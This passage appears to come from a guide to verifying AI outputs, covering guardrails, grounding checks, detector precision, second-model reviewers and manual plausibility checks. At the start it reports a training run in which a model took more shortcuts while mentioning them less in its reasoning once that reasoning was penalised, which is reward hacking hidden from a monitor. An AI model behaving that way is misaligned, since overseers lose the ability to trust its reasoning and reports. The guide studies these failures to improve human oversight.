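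Over the run, signs of such shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with them became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone monitoring those words would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

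The run was small and not part of any released model. In a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level after Google hid the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The confessions experiment avoids this problem by rewarding the admission separately from the work.

A business needs to know how much safer an output is when the model raises no concern. Suppose an agent finishes 1,000 tasks, 200 of them with a serious error. It flags 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

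| | Flags 60% of faulty tasks | Flags 20% of faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Tasks not flagged | 800 | 880 |
| Faulty tasks among those not flagged | 80 (10%) | 160 (18%) |

In the first column, the absence of a warning halves the risk of an error from 20% to 10%, which is useful but far from enough to assume the task went well. In the second, the agent flags fewer of its errors, so the absence of a warning is almost no evidence that a task went well. Yet the manager sees warnings fall from 200 to 120 and may well conclude that the agent has improved. Warnings can fall either because the agent makes fewer errors or because it flags fewer of them. To find out which happened, someone has to compare a sample of the unflagged tasks with the invoices, the mail log or another record the agent did not write.

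## Automated checks on outputs

Software can make many of these comparisons on every output before anyone relies on it. When an output fails a guardrail, the guardrail can block it, repair it, send it back to the model for another attempt, or escalate it to a person. Blocking suits outputs that must never be released, such as a message containing another customer's account number. Repair works when the correction is known, as with a wrong total. Escalation takes staff time, so it makes most sense for cases that need judgement.

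Retrying when a guardrail rejects an answer can let more wrong answers through. Suppose a model gets a hard question wrong 90% of the time, and the guardrail catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones. With a single attempt, a wrong answer reaches the customer 18% of the time. With up to three retries, this rises to 48% if the attempts are independent, because the guardrail may miss each new wrong answer. It is safer to allow one retry and then escalate.

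The main kinds of guardrail differ in how certain their verdicts are. One invented example can go through all of them. A customer of an online shop wants to return a rug (£120) and a lamp (£48) that arrived 22 days ago. The shop's returns policy, in section 4.2, gives a full refund on unused goods within 30 days of delivery. The chatbot drafts this reply:

> Under section 4.2 of our returns policy, you can return the rug and the lamp for a full refund of £186. We'll collect them free of charge. To repack the rug, cut the strapping with a sharp knife.

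### Fixed rules

Checks written in ordinary program code are the most certain. Code can confirm that a date is valid, add up figures, or look up a cited document. Here it adds £120 and £48, gets £168, and replaces the £186 in the draft. It also confirms that the policy has a section 4.2, but not that the section supports the promise.

The way a check compares and scores values affects which errors it catches. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper about the software vendor FlowX's approach, describes matching values to a source either exactly or approximately, checking the arithmetic between fields, and combining the results into a weighted score. Approximate matching helps with names, since "Smith Ltd" and "Smith Limited" are probably the same company. But it could also accept £186 in place of £168, so amounts need an exact match. A combined score can also hide a serious error.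 If 19 of 20 equally weighted fields match, the score is 95%, even if the one that doesn't match is the amount to pay.

*GROUND* (2026) measured the effect of enforcing rules on the database queries that models write to answer business questions. The rules covered the filters a query must apply, the records each user may see and the metrics the company has defined. Without enforcement, models mishandled filters on 41–48% of questions and broke the access rules on 7.5–13%. Enforcement eliminated both errors in all three runs, even with a much weaker model.

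The system still made some errors when it had to judge what a question meant. Claude Opus 4.8 should have refused a question about year-over-year change because the company had not defined that metric, but it invented a formula in all three runs.

### Policies translated into logic

The shop's refund rule is precise enough to write as a formula:

full refund ⇔ (days since delivery ≤ 30) and (goods unused)

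The double arrow means "if and only if". Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that uses formulas like this. A language model translates the company's written policy into a format that a logic solver can read. *VERAFI* (2025) describes this approach. The translated policy contains rules, variables and sometimes custom types, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. When a customer writes in, a model also translates the question and the draft answer into those variables.

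The solver then tests whether the answer could be true or false, given the rules and the known facts. If it must be true, it is valid, and if it must be false, it is invalid. If it could be either, AWS calls it "satisfiable", which tecRacer's *The cure?* (2025) explains as true or false depending on certain assumptions. The draft promises a full refund, but the customer never said whether she had used the rug, so the result is satisfiable. The guardrail returns the draft to the model with the missing condition, and the model adds "as long as both are unused", so the promise now follows from the rules. If the goods had arrived 40 days ago, the original draft would have been invalid.

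Sometimes the service gives no verdict. It marks a translation as ambiguous if confidence in the translation falls below a threshold, as AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains. It returns "impossible" if the premises are faulty or the rules conflict, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding*.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the company's rules, but the mathematics covers only the step from formulas to verdict. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which applies formal proofs to the actions of AI agents, describes its guarantees more carefully, as relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs.

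If the translation counts the 30 days from the order instead of the delivery, any test case in which both dates fall inside the window will still pass. To expose the mistake, the shop needs a test case in which only the delivery falls inside the window, such as an order placed 33 days ago and delivered 28 days ago. AWS recommends using generated scenarios to check the rules, and sample questions and answers to check the translation.

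Many companies put the policy in the model's prompt instead of translating it into formulas. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach when a model judges text against written criteria. It takes much less work and can handle vague terms such as "reasonable wear", but it doesn't prove that an output complies with the policy. A company can combine the two approaches, as *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) does by using exact rules for whatever logic can decide and softer checks for free text.

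### Checking each claim against a source

A grounding check tests whether the supplied documents support an answer. Some products give the whole answer one verdict, while others split it into claims. *Deepchecks* (2026), a vendor's account of its own product, describes the second method. The software finds the passages most relevant to each factual statement, scores how well they support it, and combines the scores.

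The corrected draft makes three claims. The policy supports the refund on unused goods and the order record supports the £168, but nothing supports the free collection. Tools that report the share of supported claims would score this draft at 67%. *GSAR* (2026) criticises such scores for giving all supported claims equal weight, whether the support comes from a verified value or from general knowledge. Unsupported claims aren't equal either, because some, like the promise of free collection, could cost the shop money on every return. The guardrail deletes the sentence about free collection.

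Deletion is the simplest repair, but it can remove supported information along with the error. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three repairs on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. The answers came from RAGTruth, a public collection in which people have marked the passages that the source doesn't support. One answer said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible 15-year sentence but not the date. Deleting the claim lost both, whereas rewriting it kept "She could face 15 years in prison". The third repair, substituting text from the source, once replaced a sentence about a restaurant's ambiance with a supported but irrelevant one about its menu.

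Repair by deletion kept 64% of the text, and repair by rewriting kept 80%. According to a language model acting as judge, deletion reduced the share of answers with unsupported content by 39 percentage points and rewriting reduced it by 28. Two other judge models ranked the repairs in the same order but disagreed widely about the size of the effect. An empty answer would get a perfect score on this measure, so a company has to check what its repairs remove. The system edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that human annotators had considered clean.

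### Classifiers for prohibited content

A content classifier is a model that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category, such as threats or personal data. It learns from labelled examples, and category boundaries are often vague, so its results are the least certain of the four checks. The shop's classifier flags the "sharp knife" as violence and sends the draft to an employee, who sees that the sentence is harmless and releases it.

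*Poly-Guard* (2025) compared such classifiers across 16 categories and found wide differences, even between versions of the same product. Stricter filtering usually has a downside. With *PL-Guard* (2026), which combines a classifier with explicit rules, a model complied with fewer unsafe requests but also refused more harmless ones. These classifiers also don't check whether anything is true, so the reply would have passed if it had politely promised a refund of £1,680.

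| Check | Result for the refund reply | Action | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Wrong total; section 4.2 exists | Repair | The total matches the order | Whether section 4.2 supports the promise |
| Formal policy check | Condition missing | Retry | The promise follows from the encoded rules | Whether the translation is right and the rules are current |
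| Grounding check | Free collection has no source | Repair | The file appears to support what remains | Whether the file is right |
| Content classifier | "Sharp knife" flagged | Escalate | Little, since it only estimates a probability | Whether the reply is true |

Suppose the shop shortened its return period to 14 days last month, but nobody updated the chatbot's file or the encoded rules. The corrected reply accurately summarizes the old policy, so it passes every check and gives the customer a return period that the shop no longer offers. A fixed rule that compares the version of the chatbot's file with the version on the legal department's site would catch this.

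### Why most alarms can be false

Fixed rules rarely raise false alarms when the data are in order. Grounding checks and classifiers regularly do, and the share of their alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare faults are. If 3% of 10,000 outputs are faulty, a detector that catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones will raise 240 correct alarms and 970 false ones.

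| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Good | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,210 | 8,790 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 1,210 alarms are real, or about 20%. This share is called precision, and the share of faults that the detector catches (here 80%) is called recall. If *r* is the share of outputs that are faulty, *d* the recall and *f* the share of good outputs wrongly flagged, then

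precision = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

The detector is still useful. At five minutes per output, reviewers need about 101 hours to read the flagged outputs, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000, and the time spent per fault found falls from 167 minutes to 25. But they spend about 81 of the 101 hours on outputs without faults, and people who see four false alarms for every real fault may stop checking carefully.

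The detector that selected the 916 answers for repair had almost exactly these rates, with a recall of 78.5% and false alarms on 10% of clean answers. Yet 81% of its alarms were real, because 35% of the answers in the test were faulty. If only 3% of a company's outputs were faulty, about 20% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A vendor can therefore accurately report a precision of 81% from a test, even though a customer would get a much lower figure in use. Precision also falls as models improve, because fewer outputs are faulty. At a fault rate of 1%, only 7% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

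### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and the company decides which scores count as failures. Mulakkayala and colleagues show how this choice affects the workload. They compared a model's support scores for 6,921 claims with human annotations, which marked 1,206 as unsupported.

| Flag claims scoring below | Claims flagged | Real errors | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
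| 0.10 | 2,050 | 952 | 1,098 | 254 |
| 0.50 | 2,584 | 1,035 | 1,549 | 171 |
| 0.90 | 3,315 | 1,098 | 2,217 | 108 |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 found 83 more errors and added 451 false alarms, or about five for each extra error. Raising it to 0.90 found another 63 errors and added 668 false alarms, or about eleven for each. Some of the false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed. Even so, more than half of the alarms were false at every threshold, although the scores had an AUROC of 0.88, which is usually considered good.

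Setting the threshold is therefore partly a staffing decision. A hospital might accept eleven false alarms to catch one more wrong dose, but a shop answering questions about rugs probably wouldn't. If the shop sets a strict threshold without adding reviewers, its staff won't have time to read the flagged answers properly.

One threshold may not suit every task. At 0.50, the system flagged 34% of claims in summaries but 50% of claims in answers to questions.

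### How detectors score in tests

Detectors do best on artificial errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University tested several detectors on four sets of answers based on supplied documents. One set, HaluEval, contains errors that a model invented on request, while the errors in the other three arose naturally. For HaluEval and two of the others, the table compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to judge the answers, with a small Mistral model that the team trained for the task.

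| Test set | Errors | Claude: precision | Claude: recall | Trained model: precision | Trained model: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Invented on request | 78% | 87% | 99.9% | 99% |
| RAGTruth questions | Natural | 48% | 86% | 64% | 70% |
| Trivia+ | Natural | 60% | 82% | 58% | 77% |

The trained model's near-perfect result on HaluEval would badly mislead a buyer, because errors that a model makes on request apparently look different from those it makes by accident. All the detectors also did worse on Trivia+ when the source was longer than 5,000 characters (only two or three pages). About 35% of the answers in Trivia+ were faulty, but at a fault rate of 3%, only about 8% of Claude's alarms would be correct.

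Both detectors use old models, and newer ones probably do better. *Just Ask Jev* (September 2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.82 for its own detector across six hallucination test sets. On RAGTruth, replacing a general question with one written for the task raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.88. In one false alarm, the detector flagged a reply that mentioned a report only to say that the source text didn't mention it.

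A model's activations may also hold information that its verdict leaves out. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had an open model read the source, question and answer, then trained a probe on its activations. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.166 higher than that achieved by asking the same model directly.

Rankings of detectors go out of date quickly. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* combines 11 datasets in which experts labelled whether a document supports a claim, but its results are from 2024, when a small model from Bespoke Labs came first. Bespoke Labs, a vendor, reports a score of 77.4% for its own model and 71.8% for Vectara's competing detector, and says its model answers in about 200 milliseconds. Checking the whole benchmark could cost $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model on the user's own hardware. There may be no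 single best detector. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that results depended on both the task and the model that wrote the answers.

Other well-known leaderboards rank the models that write answers rather than the detectors that check them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, averages accuracy on questions about images, factual recall, web search and grounding in a supplied document. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* summarises the first results as showing that even the best models get about one fact in three wrong, and cautions readers about who is doing the measuring. For a chatbot that answers from a policy file, the grounding score is more relevant than the average. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) tested grounding on shopping and gaming questions, where GPT-5.1 passed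 70.8% of the checks and Gemini 3 Pro 38.0%.

Vectara sells a hallucination detector and uses it to score its own leaderboard. Models summarise more than 7,700 articles, and each model's published rate is the share of its summaries that the detector flags. In late 2025 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%. The vendor blog CodingFleet reported a rate of 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, from a May 2026 snapshot.

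Such rates include the detector's mistakes. The detector in the 10,000-output example would report 12.1% when the true rate was 3%. Vectara's detector can't be raising that many false alarms on Flash-Lite's summaries, or it would have flagged far more than 3.3% of them. But it might raise more on models that paraphrase freely, and those models could then rank lower because of their style.

### Amazon's product catalogue

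Amazon's catalogue has hundreds of millions of products, and sellers add or edit millions of listings a day, according to ZenML's *LLM-Powered Product Catalogue Quality Control at Scale* (2025). Amazon's older machine-learning checks worked well for structured details but poorly for complicated descriptions. The company then adapted language models to the catalogue. They recognise standard attribute values, collect synonyms for them and detect wrong data.

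Collecting synonyms reduces false alarms, because a check that accepts only "navy" will flag "dark blue" as an error in every listing that uses it. If the detector with the 10% false-alarm rate processed a million edits a day, and 3% of them were faulty, it would flag 97,000 good edits every day. Reviewers could not keep up with that, so a system of this size has to settle most cases automatically.

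Amazon reports gains mainly in speed and coverage. It says updates now take days instead of weeks, and that the system has saved thousands of hours of human review. Amazon Science's *Using LLMs to improve Amazon product listings* adds that the company can now check parts of the catalogue that were previously too expensive to cover. These are the company's own claims, and none of them measures how often the system makes errors.

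Amazon also uses language models to draft new listings, and sellers accept nearly 80% of the drafts, according to AWS News' *Going beyond AI assistants* (2025). That figure doesn't measure accuracy either, because a seller in a hurry may accept a draft that gives the wrong wattage for a lamp, and another may reject a correct one because the wording is dull. To find out whether listings have become more accurate, someone would have to check random samples of listings from before and after the change against the products.

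## Using a second model as the reviewer

Comparing listings with products takes staff time, so many companies give this kind of checking to another AI model. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI. Of those surveyed, 81% used AI as an everyday tool, and 56% had relied on AI output for an important decision, only to learn later that it was false or misleading. Even so, some now use one AI to check the facts in another's output. In a survey by the software vendor Databox (2026), 37% of respondents had checked an AI answer in the previous 30 days by putting the same question to a different AI, while 23% had gone back to the source.

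Disagreement between models is a useful warning, and a company can also give the second model the finished output and the source and ask it to look for faults. Databox is therefore too sweeping when it concludes that a "second guess is not a check". It argues that the other model learned from the same text and makes the same kinds of mistake, and it is right that a second model adds little if it misses the same errors.

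### Why the misses have to differ

Suppose reviewers A and B each miss 30% of faulty outputs. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If their misses have a correlation of ρ (0 means unrelated, 1 means always the same), and each misses a share *m*, then

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

At ρ = 0.6 this gives 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.216, or about 22%.

| Per 1,000 faulty outputs | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.6 |
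|---|---|---|
| Missed by A | 300 | 300 |
| Caught by B among those | 210 | 84 |
| Missed by both | 90 | 216 |

B catches 70% of all faults in both columns, so testing B alone would not reveal the difference. A company has to run both reviewers on the same known errors and count how many neither finds. B also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of good outputs and these mistakes are independent, 19% of good outputs get at least one flag.

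Evidence on how much models' errors overlap is mixed. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with Jev, a cheaper model built to give verdicts. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at a high effort setting. This may be due to shared training, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

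*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only 16% of their errors when judging research tasks and 21% when judging coding tasks. GPT-5.4 was often too strict on coding, treating optional conditions as requirements. However, a low overlap doesn't prove that the judges err independently. If two unrelated judges each err on 30% of cases, about 18% of the errors made by either will be shared. If each errs on only 10%, the overlap expected by chance is about 5%, so an overlap of 16% would suggest shared blind spots.

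### Same model or different model

Song tested whether a different model finds different errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, 10 each of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each piece in separate sessions. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models reviewed the pieces in 900 sessions, and a program matched their findings to the 150 planted errors. The main comparison used reviewers that saw only the finished piece.

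| Reviews of each piece | Planted errors matched |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 of 150 (37%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |

The mixed pair did best, but 65 errors still got past both reviewers. If the reviewers' misses had been independent, about 54 would have. The figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 between their misses, half the value in the worked example.

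Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer, because one GPT-5.4 review matched as many errors as two Claude reviews. On the 29 pieces with complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 52% of the errors and the mixed pair matched 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. The matching program may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because it looked for Korean keywords and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in this comparison were in English. Other combinations of the same sessions gave 45–57% for mixed pairs and 30–43% for two Claude reviews, so the headline figures are at the top of both ranges.

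A different model is not automatically a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the four models, found only 20% of the planted errors per review when it had the original request, compared with an average of 27% for Claude in a new session. Some false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. By a rough keyword count, the outside models flagged a tool or feature in the text as nonexistent 136 times, apparently because it was missing from their training data. The same could happen when a company uses an outside model to review text about a product it has just launched.

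A review by the same model in a new chat was not clearly better or worse than a review in the original conversation. A second round of review in the original conversation gave significantly worse results than a single review in a new chat.

### Rejecting correct work

A reviewer often receives the first model's account of how it did the work along with the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a thorough-sounding account made reviewers more careful, although companies might worry that it would make them careless. Five models judged restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations met every criterion and half broke one. For each one that broke a criterion, the customer reviews supplied as evidence included one that exposed the error. The study varied only the labelling of the customer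 reviews and the first model's account, which ranged from nothing to eight steps that included a claim to have double-checked a criterion.

Across 4,551 judgements, the models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But as the account became more detailed, three models rejected more of the correct recommendations.

| Correct recommendations rejected | No account | Longest account | Longest account, evidence labelled |
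|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

The last column adds the restaurant's name to each customer review. Without those names, the reason the reviewing models gave for about 60% of their wrong rejections was that it was unclear which restaurant a customer review described. An office system that combines excerpts from several contracts without naming them could create the same problem. Adding the names eliminated this reason, but wrong rejections still rose with the length of the account. In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the model treated a criterion that no customer review confirmed as one the restaurant had failed.

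False rejections rose much less for two Claude models when the evidence had no labels, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Even these rates would send a lot of sound work back for correction. Qwen, the worst reviewer, reported an average confidence of 94% when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95% when it correctly accepted one, so its stated confidence would not have helped identify the false rejections.

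### Approving faulty work

The restaurant errors were easy to find because one customer review plainly contradicted the recommendation. Errors in longer documents are harder to find. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open models review 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. He had planted 145 errors across 55 of the papers, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times in the abstract when the results reported 2.25. He kept evidence in each of these papers that contradicted the error, so a careful reader could find it.

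When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. When told to check the abstract against the results, and claims about figures against the images, they found 22.2%. They also gave high scores to almost every paper, including about 7 out of 10 for papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected with an average score of 3.4. Supplying the figures raised the scores further but reduced the share of errors found. When the models received only text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given.

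Both models are well behind today's best, so the 12.1% is a poor guide to what a current model would find. The result still shows why a favourable review is weak evidence that any checking took place. Alharbi also had one of the models act as editor and decide which papers to accept. It agreed with the conference's decisions 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted every paper with an average model score of at least 6.

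A reassuring note from other software can also mislead a reviewer. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this on 916 pairs of program functions, each pair containing a version with a security flaw and a repaired version. Models from four vendors judged the code after being given notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others falsely described a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing.

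False reassurance lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models therefore checked more when a mistake would only have caused extra work than when it would have let a flaw through. A false note that "all totals match the ledger" could similarly lead a model reviewing a financial report to miss errors.

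This seems to conflict with the restaurant experiment, where a false claim of double-checking did not hide any errors. The results probably differ because a claim is easier to contradict when the evidence is a sentence about high prices than when the reviewer has to notice a missing line of code.

Liu and Gao also tried ways to make the models more sceptical. Telling the models to treat reassurances as claims to verify worked well at first but failed on new code. Checking each note against the code in a separate request, then showing the reviewer which notes were false, worked better. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring, without reducing it when the notes were true. For another model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

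### Cheap, tireless and improving

Supporters of model review can fairly reply that the alternative is often no review at all. A model can read every page of every report at any hour, which a person with half an hour can't do. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 reviewed each piece alongside the original request and listed roughly seven suspected faults, of which about two matched planted errors. Some of the others may have been real but unplanted faults. If checking each suspected fault takes three minutes, a person can find about two of the five planted errors in 21 minutes, which may be much better than skimming the piece.

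Reviewers are also improving. The Claude models resisted the long accounts much better than the three open models, and the strongest models at the end of 2026 are newer than any in these experiments. But better models also write the work under review, and the errors they leave may be harder to find. Kim and colleagues found that stronger models also make more similar errors. If this holds, a better reviewer may catch more errors overall but a smaller share of those the writer missed. A model reviewer can also repeat the same mistake in every report.

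Beyond its price, the cost of a review includes missed errors and false rejections. Chen and colleagues calculated the effect of moving from no account to a detailed one when the evidence had no labels and half of the work was faulty. Missed errors fell from 1.4% to zero, but false rejections rose from 39% to 60%. The extra detail would be worthwhile only if a missed error cost about 15 times as much as a false rejection.

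### Listing faults instead of approving work

Model review is best used to list suspected faults for a person to check against the source. A wrong entry wastes a few minutes. Model review is less suited to final approval, which relies on the absence of complaints as evidence that the work is sound. Even the best pair in Song's experiment left 43% of the planted errors unmentioned.

Letting the reviewer replace the answer is also risky. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, gave two small open models 96 tasks in which they had to choose the best of seven options without breaking a set limit. When the reviewer could freely override a correct choice, each model replaced 85 of the 96 with something worse. Ali then accepted a replacement only if the reviewer gave figures, verifiable by software, showing that the original broke the limit and the new option did not. This rule protected every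 correct choice and still allowed all the successful repairs of choices that broke the limit. However, the reviewer could no longer improve a choice that was acceptable but not the best. In another set of tasks, about choosing public projects, the rule prevented many useful changes.

Simply letting the reviewer keep, replace or escalate the choice was less reliable. With these options, one model kept all 48 correct choices in a further test, while the other replaced all 48. Neither escalated any case to a person.

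The experiments support several settings for a reviewer that lists faults:

- **A capable model from a different family.** The gain in Song's experiment came from adding GPT-5.4 to Claude, and a weak outside model did worse. A different model also avoids the tendency of models to favour their own writing.
- **Specific instructions to verify.** These roughly doubled the share of errors found in Alharbi's papers. Separate requests for individual claims are worth trying where the stakes justify the cost.
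- **The original sources, with each excerpt labelled.** The reviewer needs the contract or ledger itself, since a note saying that someone has checked it can be false. Leaving out the first model's long account of its work may also reduce false rejections.

For the summary of an office lease, the request could be: "For each date and amount, quote the clause that supports it. List any that have no supporting clause, and any clause about ending the lease that the summary omits." Software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the lease, which catches invented quotations. A person then reads the listed faults alongside the relevant clauses and decides whether to send the summary. An empty list should not be enough to release it, because both models may have missed the same clause, such as one that lets the landlord end the lease early.

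## Checking an output for plausibility by hand

Even if a second model lists no faults in a document, someone still has to decide whether to send it. Few organisations have time to compare every output with its sources line by line. In a plausibility check, the reviewer quickly tests whether an output is consistent with itself, with what they already know and with a few outside facts, without redoing the work.

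A plausibility check differs from proofreading, which covers spelling, layout, links and page numbers. The Australian official who sent Deloitte twelve corrections was mostly proofreading. A plausibility check is also less thorough than full verification, in which a reviewer traces every claim to its source and repeats every calculation. Chris Rudge's doubt about the invented law book came from a plausibility check, and it took further enquiries to confirm it.

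### Setting the expectation first

Auditors have a formal version of this check called analytical procedures. The *International Standard on Auditing 520 Analytical Procedures* defines them as evaluating financial information by analysing "plausible relationships among both financial and non-financial data". One of its examples is payroll. A company with 200 employees, each on a fixed salary of £32,000, should have a payroll of about £6.4 million. An auditor who finds £6.5 million in the accounts may need to examine fewer individual payments, while a figure of £7.9 million would need an explanation.

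The standard sets conditions for using such a comparison as evidence. The auditor must consider whether the method suits the figure and whether the data behind the estimate are reliable. The estimate must be precise enough to reveal an error that matters. The auditor must also decide how large a difference to accept without investigating, and should accept less when the risk is higher.

The standard doesn't explicitly say that the auditor must form the expectation before seeing the reported figure. But ACCA, a professional body for accountants, calls forming an independent expectation the first and most important step. The order matters because people tend to fixate on the first answer they see. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* describes people doing this with AI-generated content even when they know it may contain errors. Someone who sees £7.9 million first can easily think of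 a reason for it, such as overtime or a good year for bonuses.

According to ACCA, an expectation can be a number, a percentage, a direction or an approximation. Reviewers can also form expectations about text. Before reading a summary of a supply contract, a reviewer might write "notice period of one to three months, some cap on liability, price fixed for at least a year".

### The procedure

1. **Write down the expected answer or range before opening the output.** Use a source the model did not use, if possible, and decide how far off a figure can be before it needs investigating.
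2. **Test magnitudes, units, dates and totals.** Compare large figures with something familiar, such as an amount per employee or per customer. Check that the currency and the period are right and that the parts add up.
3. **Look for contradictions within the output.** A report might describe a supplier as debt-free on page 1 and mention its bank loan on page 3.
4. **Pick the claims on which the conclusion rests.** These are the ones that would change the decision if they were wrong, and there are often only two or three.
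5. **Trace those claims to the original source.** The original is the contract, ledger or published accounts, and a summary written by the same model doesn't count.
6. **Ask what is missing.** A short list of what such a document should contain helps, because an omission leaves nothing on the page to look wrong.
7. **Record what was checked, and against what.** Also record what was not checked, so that the next reader doesn't assume somebody verified everything.

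### A one-page supplier brief

A water company is considering a contract with Brackwater Pumps, an invented manufacturer. A model has read Brackwater's accounts and website and written this brief:

> Brackwater Pumps makes pumps for water companies and factories. It has 240 employees. In the year to March 2026 it had revenue of £384 million: £241 million from UK water companies, £98 million from UK factories and £45 million from exports. Operating profit was £27 million, or 7% of revenue. Revenue has grown by an average of 6% a year since 2021. Our contract would be worth £4 million a year, about 1% of Brackwater's revenue, so the company would not depend on us. We recommend signing for three years.

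Before opening the brief, the reviewer finds that Brackwater has about 240 staff, according to its website, and that the company's current pump supplier has revenue of about £168,000 per employee. She allows a wide margin and expects Brackwater's revenue to be £100,000 to £250,000 per employee, or £24 million to £60 million in total. She expects average growth of between −2% and 10% a year for a manufacturer like this.

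| Step | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | £384 million against £24–60 million | More than six times the top of the range |
| Totals | 241 + 98 + 45, and 27 ÷ 384 | Both correct |
| Growth | 6% against −2% to 10% | Within the range |
| Contradictions | Each statement against the others | None found |
| Key claim | Revenue against the published accounts | £38.4 million |
| Missing items | The brief against a list for new suppliers | No mention of debts; the accounts show a £5 million loan due in 2027 |

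Text-extraction software dropped the decimal points from a set of scanned accounts, making every figure in the table ten times too large. The totals still added up and the profit margin was still 7%, so a program that recalculated every sum would have found no error. A reviewer could catch the mistake only by checking the table against a figure from outside it. Revenue per employee, for example, came out at £1.6 million when it should have been £160,000.

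The reviewer can't tell from the mismatch alone which figure is wrong, since Brackwater could also have had 2,400 employees. They have to check the accounts. The corrected revenue changes the recommendation, because the contract would bring in about 10% of Brackwater's revenue, and the loan falls due before the contract ends.

The brief contains another error, which she doesn't find. It says growth has averaged 6% since 2021, but the true figure is 3%. She didn't trace the 6% because she had no reason to doubt it and the recommendation doesn't depend on it. The accounts she opened cover only two years, so she couldn't have checked it against them anyway. Her record reads: "Revenue and loan checked against the 2026 accounts. Growth since 2021 and the split of sales not checked." A colleague who later wants to use the 6% to judge whether Brackwater can take on more work can see from the record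 that it needs checking first.

### Why the remaining errors look ordinary

A plausibility check can catch only errors that put a figure outside the expected range. If the true growth rate is 3% and the reviewer expects anything from −2% to 10%, she will accept a wrong figure that is up to five points too low or seven points too high. A narrower range would catch more errors, but to tell 6% from 3% she would need to know the answer to within a point or two, and she might as well look up the figure instead of estimating it that closely.

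Breaking a figure into parts can make it easier to check. According to the auditing standard, analytical procedures may work better on individual sections of a business than on the whole. If the brief had listed revenue for each year since 2021, the reviewer could have compared one or two of the older figures with past accounts in a few minutes.

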